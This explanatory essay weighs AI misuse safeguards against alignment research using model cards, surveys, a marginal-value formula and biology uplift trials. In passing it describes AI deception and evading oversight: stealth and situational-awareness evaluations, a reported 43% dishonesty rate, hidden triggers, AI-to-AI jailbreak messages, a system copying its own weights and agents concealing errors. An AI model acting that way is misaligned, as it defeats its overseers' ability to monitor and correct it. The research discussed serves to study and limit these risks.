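# Misuse safeguards or alignment research: how AI safety money and staff should be divided

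## The two kinds of work and the dispute between them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its effort goes to two problems, misuse and misalignment. Misuse happens when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Misalignment happens when the AI system itself acts against its developer's intentions. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for work on both, and the people who fund and do this work disagree about how to divide money and staff between the two.

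The distinction depends on who wants the harm. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, described misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its human creators did not. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, define both relative to the developer's intent. In their scheme, a misuser instructs the system to cause harm that the developer does not want, and a misaligned system knowingly causes such harm without being instructed to. They use "knowingly" loosely, to include a system whose training taught it to believe that some harmful action is good. They set aside harm that AI systems cause by mistake, which they expect ordinary testing to limit, and harm that arises from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

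### What the work consists of

A misuse safeguard is a measure by an AI developer that stops or detects misuse. Developers monitor accounts, check customers' identities and train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block dangerous requests or answers. These measures work only while the developer controls the model. Most customers have API access, meaning they use the model through the developer's servers. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it elsewhere and remove the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights. When the weights are not public, protecting them from theft is also a misuse safeguard.

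Tuning a classifier for virology requests is a typical task. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, do this. They sort uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that may be legitimate but is relevant to the threat. They then generate artificial requests and answers for each group and train a language model on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. The middle group causes most of the difficulty, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can have the same question about growing a virus. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from the blocks and accepts that its classifiers will sometimes stop innocent conversations. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that Claude stopped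 mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The commenter guessed that the setting's genetically engineered cat-human characters had triggered the filter.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including when nobody can check every action. That condition matters most for general agents, systems that plan and act over long periods across many kinds of task with little supervision. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities pass those of its overseer. They therefore plan to train the system to have the right aims, and also to monitor it and limit its access as they would for an untrusted insider, in case the training fails.

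One task in alignment research is to test whether an agent behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching. A researcher gives the agent the same job twice, once in surroundings that suggest the developer reads every log and once in surroundings that suggest nobody does, then compares the agent's actions and reports across the two runs. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well in both runs, which would make the comparison worthless, so researchers also measure the abilities that such deception would require. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (working out facts about its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 in stealth (getting round oversight unnoticed).

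A related test compares what a model says with what it believes. xAI questioned its model Grok 4 in situations that rewarded lying, then asked about the same facts in a neutral setting. The company's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43%.

### Why there is a choice to make

Funders have reason to argue about which dangers to address first because AI systems' abilities have grown unevenly. Grok 4 scored 60% through its API on a test of practical virology, against 22% for human experts, yet outside testers found that it could not match a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a similar gap in the agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. Biologists rated the agent's answers close to those of a specialist but found it weaker at tasks that required it to act. In a simulated company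 network, it could not complete a break-in, even with hints, until the testers supplied part of the solution code. A high score on a biology test shows knowledge that could help with a weapon, though xAI cautioned that it does not necessarily show increased risk. A model can have that knowledge well before it becomes a competent general agent.

People in the field argued from this order of events before the test results existed. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 forum post, argued that the world would pass through a series of capable but limited systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that some people would use each of them for harm. Its evidence was modest. OpenAI had stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography and pictures of famous people, and users of the freely available Stable Diffusion promptly made both.

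The post took aim at an estimate by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, of a 15% chance that loss of control over AGI would end or permanently cripple humanity, given that someone built AGI by 2070. The author objected that this figure applied only if humanity first survived the deliberate misuse of earlier systems:

P(misalignment catastrophe) = P(humanity gets as far as the alignment problem) × P(catastrophe, given that it does)

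With 15% as the second factor, the author put the product "well below 5%", which requires a first factor under one third. The author counted several ways humanity might never face the alignment problem in full: a catastrophe from misuse, misuse work that happens to solve much of alignment, or a halt to AI research. The author therefore concluded that "alignment-first is the wrong order". One reply objected that misuse would have to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction to prevent humanity from ever meeting the alignment problem, and the person replying did not expect that from systems short of superintelligence. The author gave no estimate of how likely such a catastrophe was.

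### How the choice became practical in 2025

A developer can argue in two ways that a model is safe from misuse. In what Shah and colleagues call an inability case, the developer uses tests to show that the model cannot do a dangerous task. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to do it but argues that the safeguards will hold, citing the results of testers' attempts to break them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies made inability cases for biological weapons, but by late August four of them had changed their argument.

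Anthropic introduced protections in May with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic said that acting early allowed it to test and refine the protections before it needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, its first product to receive that rating (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating, with the same reservation.

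Google DeepMind announced on 1 August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level, and meanwhile relied on added mitigations and an internal safety case. Later that month, xAI said it had deployed filters because of Grok 4's strong biological and chemical abilities. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) acknowledged in general terms that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to such weapons.

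Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all presented the step as precautionary, so it does not prove that their models could have helped a terrorist. It shows that the companies were no longer willing to say the models could not. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says they never had good evidence for their earlier claims either. "Load-bearing" is a fair description because the companies' safety claims now fail if the safeguards fail, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* uses the same word for OpenAI's position after July.

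The change meant that companies needed more staff. A company that makes an inability claim needs people to test each new model, but one that relies on safeguards also needs people to maintain classifiers, watch accounts, repair newly discovered weaknesses and guard the weights for as long as the model is on sale. For alignment, Google DeepMind still made an inability claim in its model card, because Deep Think's low scores in stealth and situational awareness kept it below the critical level for deceptive behaviour. The company's case for releasing the model therefore included misuse safeguards but no proof that the model had good intentions.

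### Four positions

People who would put misuse first think it will cause harm sooner and that developers already know ways to reduce it. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* argues that humanity could solve alignment and still suffer a catastrophe from what people choose to do with AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) see a tension between the two risks because aligned AGI brings dangers of misuse.

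People who prioritize alignment regard misuse through an API as the smaller and easier problem, and they fear that work on it draws effort away from alignment. The AI Lab Watch post argues that developers largely know how to prevent such misuse, that attackers can turn to open-weight, stolen or poorly guarded models instead, and that companies can withdraw their models from wide use if misuse becomes serious.

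Another group accepts that somebody must do the misuse work but objects to paying for it out of AI safety budgets. Governments and foundations already fund biosecurity and cybersecurity, and this group thinks those budgets should cover AI misuse as well. The argument applies most directly to downstream defence, meaning protection outside the AI system, such as screening DNA orders or patching software.

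Finally, some people think the two kinds of work complement each other. They expect tools for monitoring, testing and securing models to help against both malicious users and misaligned systems, so money spent on one kind of work also advances the other. The 2022 post argues for putting misuse first but also takes a version of this view, predicting that a system safe from a cunning adversary's commands would almost certainly be safe from unintended harm too.

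### Disputes about the categories

All four positions treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems. In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction. He argued that it suits AI systems that people use as tools but no longer holds once the systems become agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful by itself, and from then on it behaves much like an agent that adopted the harmful goal unprompted.

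According to Ngo, the technical work also overlaps. Developers need similar tools to monitor users and to monitor AI agents. Finding a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a model is similar to finding out whether a model will one day stop behaving well. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, usually comes from a human, but one AI could also send another a message that sets off bad behaviour.

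Ngo added that the term "misuse" makes it easy to overlook large differences between misusers. A government worried about terrorists may want to stop companies from publishing model weights, but if the danger is a hostile state that will have advanced AI anyway, publication might help the defenders more. He would rather talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, and in most cases he would not ask whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

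Shah and colleagues keep the split between misuse and alignment because they hold that defences against bad human actors differ a good deal from defences against bad AI actors, a claim Ngo disputes. They grant that real cases can mix the two, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights. For the work that companies were doing in 2025, their argument is stronger than Ngo's. A virology classifier withholds answers from a person who would do the laboratory work himself, but it does nothing about an agent that conceals its errors in a programming job. Ngo's argument becomes stronger as more misuse involves agents, and it is already strong for monitoring.

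Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides misuse into two kinds according to how powerful the misuser is. In the first, AI gives weak actors the means to do great harm. His example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon beyond its own skill, and he notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo seriously tried to make such weapons and failed. This kind is a grave problem only where AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the second, AI gives already powerful people far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use it to stage a coup and stay in power permanently, or the chief executive of an AI company might try to become a dictator.

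Refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data can hinder a terrorist but do little against a leader who is fully authorised to use the system. The definition in Shah and colleagues' paper may not even count a chief executive's coup as misuse, since he would be acting with the developer's intent. Shlegeris favours other remedies, including security against insiders and transparency about what AI companies are doing, which would make a small conspiracy harder to hide. He worries that people justify spending on safeguards by citing misuse in general, and that too little then goes to preventing the concentration of power. One reply to him argued that safeguards still have a limited role, because if the ordinary model firmly refuses to help with a coup, the chief executive needs a version without safety training. A company can restrict access to that version, but this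 helps only if the chief executive cannot waive the restrictions.

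## How to compare one more dollar or researcher in each field

Suppose a foundation can pay for one more researcher, in either misuse safeguards or alignment. To choose between them, it needs to know how large each danger is, how much she could achieve in each field, and how many people already work there. Her marginal value is the good she would do given everyone already working in the field, and it can be higher in the field that deals with the smaller danger.

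People who choose between causes often split this question into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the amount of harm at stake, tractability is the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would remove, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives for its size. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* relates its formulae to a three-factor model of this kind that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have used.

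Many people score these factors loosely. For example, a guide co-written by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks gives research areas up to three dots for each factor. All four of its alignment areas get three dots for importance and three for neglectedness. For tractability, getting AI systems to do moral philosophy gets one dot and the other areas get two. These ratings can help a student pick a project, but a funder cannot use them to divide a budget, because nobody has said how much importance one dot of tractability is worth.

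### The formula

Let R be the remaining risk of catastrophe from a problem, S the effort now going into it, and t the share of R that each doubling of effort would remove. If effort grows from S to S′, it doubles log₂(S′/S) times, so:

risk removed = R × t × log₂(S′/S)

The slope of this curve at the present level of effort is the value of one more unit:

marginal value = R × t / (S × ln 2)

Here R is importance, t is tractability, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Dividing by S accounts for neglectedness, so a researcher who joins a field of 100 people adds ten times as much as one who joins an otherwise identical field of 1,000.

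A funder who could divide all the effort from scratch would move people to the field with the higher marginal value until the two values were equal. That happens when R × t / S is the same in both fields, so in the best division S is proportional to R × t. This assumes that each doubling removes the same amount of risk, R × t. A second doubling would have less risk left to remove, but the approximation is good enough for modest changes.

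R has to be an absolute probability. Owen Cotton-Barratt specifies this for a very similar formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). The figure for alignment must therefore already be adjusted for the chance that humanity never faces the problem, as the Future Fund's 15% was in the 2022 forum post.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose misuse has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each doubling of safeguard work would cut that chance by a fifth. Misalignment has a 6% chance, but doubling alignment research would cut it by only a twentieth. The table shows the best division under these estimates and after two changes to them.

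| Invented case | Misuse: R × t | Alignment: R × t | Best split, misuse to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 2% × 20% = 0.4 points | 6% × 5% = 0.3 points | 57 to 43 |
| Alignment's t is 10% | 2% × 20% = 0.4 points | 6% × 10% = 0.6 points | 40 to 60 |
| Alignment's t is 5% again, but safeguards reach a quarter of misuse risk | 0.5% × 20% = 0.1 points | 6% × 5% = 0.3 points | 25 to 75 |

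Under the starting estimates, misuse gets the larger share even though misalignment is three times as dangerous. The first reversal comes from changing only alignment's tractability, t. The two fields tie when t for alignment is about 6.7%, so an error of less than two percentage points in that estimate would change the answer.

The last row varies the share of misuse risk that safeguards cover. One company's safeguards don't stop an attacker who uses another company's model or an open-weight one, so only part of the 2% counts. The two fields tie when safeguards cover three quarters of misuse risk.

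Where the next person should go depends on how many people already work on each problem, as well as on the best split. Suppose 700 people work on the two problems. On the starting estimates, 400 of them should be on misuse and 300 on alignment. If 500 are already on misuse and 200 on alignment, one more person in alignment would remove nearly twice as much risk as one more in misuse. Someone can therefore believe that misuse deserves most of the effort and still advise a friend to go into alignment. S also has to include everybody's work, including that of engineers at AI companies. A foundation that counts only its own grants will overestimate how neglected a field is.

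### Why returns might diminish this way, and when they do not

The formula assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves the same amount. Cotton-Barratt argues that when people cannot tell how hard a problem is to within several factors of ten, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources they spend. For example, if alignment is equally likely to take 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, going from 100 to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes a tenth as many additional researcher-years.

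If the possible difficulty is spread evenly over six factors of ten, one doubling covers about a twentieth of the range, so t is about 5%. If it is spread over three, t is about 10%. Cotton-Barratt uses the same two spans to show that this term can change the result only by a factor of two, so he leaves it out of his simpler model. But a factor of two can reverse a close comparison. The first reversal in the invented example amounts to deciding that the difficulty of alignment spans three factors of ten instead of six, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that.

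Misuse safeguards are more like many separate problems, such as jailbreaks, stolen weights and false identities, than like one problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for such fields, reasoning that people first solve the problems that need the fewest resources, so each later one takes more. Drug development fits this pattern, since the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources spent on finding them have grown exponentially.

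Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic law predicts early in a field's life and lower near its end. He cites a count of leading contributors to scientific fields, which followed a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones. Under a square root, each doubling multiplies the output by 1.4, so growth in a young field adds more than the logarithmic law implies. Alignment research is young, while some safeguard work may be near the end, where the problem is well understood. A company that knows it needs ten engineers to maintain a classifier gains little from an eleventh, and in that case Cotton-Barratt would model the difficulty directly.

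The best division is also more lopsided when returns diminish more slowly. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns to its grants but modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve. Doubling the spending cuts the marginal value by about 23% on that curve, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. If both fields began with equal effort, the starting estimates in the invented example would give a split of 68 to 32 on the flatter curve, instead of 57 to 43. If returns didn't diminish, the better field would get everything. Cotton-Barratt warns that his conclusions depend a good deal on assuming logarithmic returns.

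### The argument under a job advertisement

Dave Orr, who leads the Safeguards team at Anthropic, advertised for machine-learning engineers in a 2025 forum post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. They would build classifiers and probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity). Both run on every exchange with the company's Opus model.

A commenter replied that most people able to do this job "could do something even better", such as reducing misalignment risk. The commenter's reasons fit the formula fairly well. One was that misuse poses less risk than misalignment, so its R is lower.

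The commenter also argued that misuse through an API is much closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution. But a problem that is easy to make progress on has a high t, which is a reason to work on it. The commenter's point makes sense if other people are going to solve the problem anyway. R should then be the risk that will remain after they solve it, and S should include the work they are about to do. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this in his version by counting the total effort a problem will receive before anyone needs the solution.

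The commenter's other reasons were about how many models each kind of work would affect. Like the AI Lab Watch post, the commenter pointed to stolen models and to open-weight models, which they estimated were about 6 to 12 months behind the best. They argued that even among models used through an API, most of the misuse risk comes from companies other than Anthropic. They doubted that Anthropic's safeguards would help those companies, but thought its alignment research might improve safety at several of them. The last row of the invented example illustrates this argument with numbers.

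Orr agreed that alignment work is extremely important and disputed only the claim about other companies. He thought that good safeguards at Anthropic would encourage a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practice. Anthropic's actions had influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind. Another participant asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, which would give other companies a clear way to adopt it, and was told that Anthropic planned to.

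Orr's testimony is first-hand but reflects only one person's experience. The four companies' move to safeguards in 2025 does not settle the matter either, since they may have copied one another, or their models may just have reached similar abilities at about the same time.

His reply also did not address open-weight and stolen models. In the invented example, safeguards have to reach three quarters of misuse risk before misuse work gets an equal share. If open-weight and stolen models accounted for more than a quarter of that risk, alignment would get the larger share even if every other company copied Anthropic perfectly. The dispute therefore depends more on how much of the risk comes from models that no developer controls than on how well good practice spreads.

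Another commenter thought the main case for safeguards was that the work transfers to misalignment, but still advised people who care mostly about misalignment to prefer Anthropic's alignment team unless they had a strong comparative advantage elsewhere. An engineer who is three times as productive at training classifiers as at alignment research should choose safeguards unless the marginal value of alignment work is more than three times as high.

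The advertisement also said that applicants needed no safety experience. Some of the people it attracted would otherwise have worked on ordinary commercial software rather than alignment research. The critic's advice is sound for somebody who is ready to do either job, but it is a weaker argument against Anthropic hiring people who would not otherwise have entered AI safety.

### How experts rank the two risks

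Neither side in that exchange offered a number for R or t, and published estimates are scarce. The forum post *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* looked for estimates and found one survey that covered both risks, but the survey did not explain why the experts held their views. The post found nothing that compared how tractable the two problems are, so a funder has to rely on her own judgement for t, which produced the first reversal in the invented example.

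The survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) and estimate how likely various causes were. The median answer for deliberate misuse, not counting war, was between 10% and 12.5%. For three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take over, the median total was 50%.

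That makes misalignment four or five times as likely as misuse to be the cause, although the gap would shrink if war counted as misuse. The respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Even if the ratio were right, the division of effort would also depend on tractability. If misalignment is four times as dangerous, the invented tractabilities of 20% for misuse and 5% for misalignment make the best split exactly even. The answers also predate the models that led companies to adopt biological safeguards.

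The later *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers given in February 2026 by 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk that year. They rated whether, "on the current margin", the community working on such risks should direct more or fewer resources to each area, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, while takeover by humans using AI averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more work on it.

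The low score for misaligned AI does not mean that the respondents thought the danger small, since their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. A person can think misalignment is the gravest risk and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere, because S is already large. The high score for human takeover concerns the seizures of power that Shlegeris separates from terrorism, so it does not show support for the usual misuse safeguards. One respondent wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably handle it in the near term.

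A commenter on the published results criticised the sample, writing that the organisers had invited people with a similar outlook and had promoted memos that urged more work on human takeover. The organisers' side replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The commenter also pointed out that respondents could read the question in two ways. Some may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have divided a fixed budget, where an increase in one area requires a cut in another. This ambiguity matters most for results close to zero, such as −0.14.

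AI researchers outside the safety field seem to rank the dangers the other way round. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 11% named malicious use as their greatest worry and 10% named misuse, against 3% for an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. But the first two groups would include people who worry about online fraud, so these figures are weak evidence about catastrophes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Safety researchers know these ideas, but they tend to have entered the field because they already found the arguments persuasive. A funder can use these surveys to see how widely informed opinion varies, but they are a poor basis for choosing between 2% and 6%.

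### When to do the work

In the 2026 summit survey, people who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. The formula can account for this difference if S includes all the effort that will be made before the danger arrives. A distant problem has years to attract more people, so each of today's researchers makes up a smaller share of the total.

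Cotton-Barratt worked this out in 2015 for two versions of the alignment problem, one in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. He compared the value of one more unit of work on each:

value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total effort on late AI / total effort on early AI)

Relevance measures how well people today can aim their work, which is easier when the danger is close. He collected guesses from researchers at his institute. The median guesses were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for the ratio of effort. Multiplied together, they made work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely. The main reason was that many more people would get the chance to work on the later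 problem.

That model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this and built a second model on the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. This model replaces relevance and future effort with the ratio of past effort on the two problems. With a median guess of 3 for that ratio, the result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on late AI becomes about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

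He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and tentatively concluded that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

The same reasoning gives extra weight to misuse safeguards if terrorists can exploit AI systems years before general agents become dangerous. Few people will have worked on safeguards by the time they are needed, whereas alignment will have had longer to attract staff before dangerous agents arrive. This advantage shrinks as the gap between the two dates narrows, and it almost disappears for someone who expects dangerous agents within three or four years.

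In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should not be confident of any date for the arrival of AI that transforms the world. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps roughly 80% of its value. Training students or founding a research field can easily be worthwhile despite that discount. He also notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today, in some cases by more than the discount reduces the value of slow projects.

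The essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world. This advice favours research that would apply to many kinds of AI system over a classifier for one company's current model. Ord suspects that people already working on transformative AI undervalue projects that take five years or more. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and he favoured a balanced portfolio. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* addresses the separate question of how fast to spend, and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

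Ord made the case for waiting in an earlier analysis that Cotton-Barratt built on. He argued that people see distant dangers poorly, so they may spend years on the wrong problem or on something that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He preferred to spend effort on choosing a direction, improving skills and recruiting until the danger was closer.

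He made an exception for work that has to happen in sequence. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats a researcher-year in 2026 and one in 2035 as interchangeable. Suppose alignment needs five discoveries, each depending on the one before and taking two years to make and test. The research must then begin ten years before the results are needed, and extra money in the final year can't make up for a late start. Safeguard work can wait longer where it consists of fitting a known kind of classifier to each new model.

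If a funder accepts this, how early alignment research has to start depends on the number of steps that must be done in order, not on the size of the budget. Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others. Judging from examples in business, he thought a lead of a couple of years was usually enough. Those examples may not apply to alignment research, because a company putting up a building knows how many floors it has planned, while alignment researchers don't know how many steps their work will take.

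## How urgent the misuse risk is

People who want misuse work funded first say that serious harm could come within a few years, and that it would then be too late to build safeguards. Their case depends on both claims. If serious misuse is ten years away, a funder can start with alignment research, some of which may have to be done in sequence. If it is close but would begin with smaller incidents, the funder can hold money back until those occur. Spending on safeguards now makes most sense against a danger that could arrive soon and without warning, and biological weapons are the main candidate.

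### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) help beginners with practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they help when classifiers don't block their answers.

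The main test was whether a person could finish three tasks: keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

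The people who had AI did better on other measures. They were ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

For a funder in 2025, the trial's results were evidence against treating novice bioterrorism as an emergency. The models available that summer did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, and an average effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. But the trial cannot rule out a doubling, which could matter if many people attempted an attack.

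### Tests at a computer

A second experiment appears to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

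The difference in tasks probably explains the gap. Better models do not, because both experiments used models from 2025, many of them the same ones. On a screen, a person answers a question that supplies the relevant facts. In a laboratory, a person has to keep samples free of contamination, recognise when cells look unhealthy, and pick the right materials from a stock list that includes irrelevant ones. Even the laboratory trial left out much of what an attacker would face, because the researchers supplied the equipment and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

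Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI has little room to help an attacker build a bioweapon. The attacker must obtain a pathogen, grow it, stabilise it, test it and release it, and a failure at any step ends the project. If a project had seven steps, each with an even chance of working, its overall chance of success would be less than 1%. Olvera says AI helps a lot with finding materials, but the other steps are physical.

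How reassuring this is depends on how many steps AI improves. If it made two of the seven steps 1.4 times as likely to work, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 1.5%. If it did the same for all seven, the chance would reach about 8%. Hong and colleagues found no sign that gains multiply in this way. They estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for finishing the whole core sequence, slightly lower than for a typical single task, although that interval is also wide.

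Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that hands-on skill is not much of an obstacle, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it by watching someone else, yet 55% of the participants without AI managed it. Participants did much worse than expected at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right fragments and reagents. The models often recommended the wrong ones.

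### Why 2025 results do not settle the question for 2026 models

Newer models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of hand skills, so SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not all that held participants back. They also show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model choosing the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model had chosen wrong ones. These findings make the trial considerably less reassuring, but they don't show that novices with better advice could produce a virus.

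Novices also didn't make full use of the models they had. On SecureBio's test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People may close some of that gap just by getting better at using chatbots.

The newest models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and asked the agents to choose it. The best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test is small,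 and the company that built it wants to improve such agents.

A trained biologist could supply that hint, but a beginner probably could not. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders did not consider any plan fully workable. If the people who gain most already have some training, trials on novices will reveal the danger late.

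The AI company Reflection ran another planning exercise before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would contain. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to measure how much danger the release would add. This comparison suits a company deciding about one release, but it is less useful to a funder because two models that both help a great deal would produce the same result as two that barely help.

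Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage, and nobody appears to have published a completed trial with 2026 models as of early November. Hong and colleagues finished their work in August 2025 and reported it the following February. A funder who waits for a positive laboratory result would therefore act on evidence about models at least six months old. By then, attackers may also need less hands-on laboratory skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, although an attacker would also need access to such a laboratory.

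Paying for the next trial is one of the better uses of money now, because it would cost far less than years of safeguard work and could change how much of that work looks worthwhile.

### Cyberattacks

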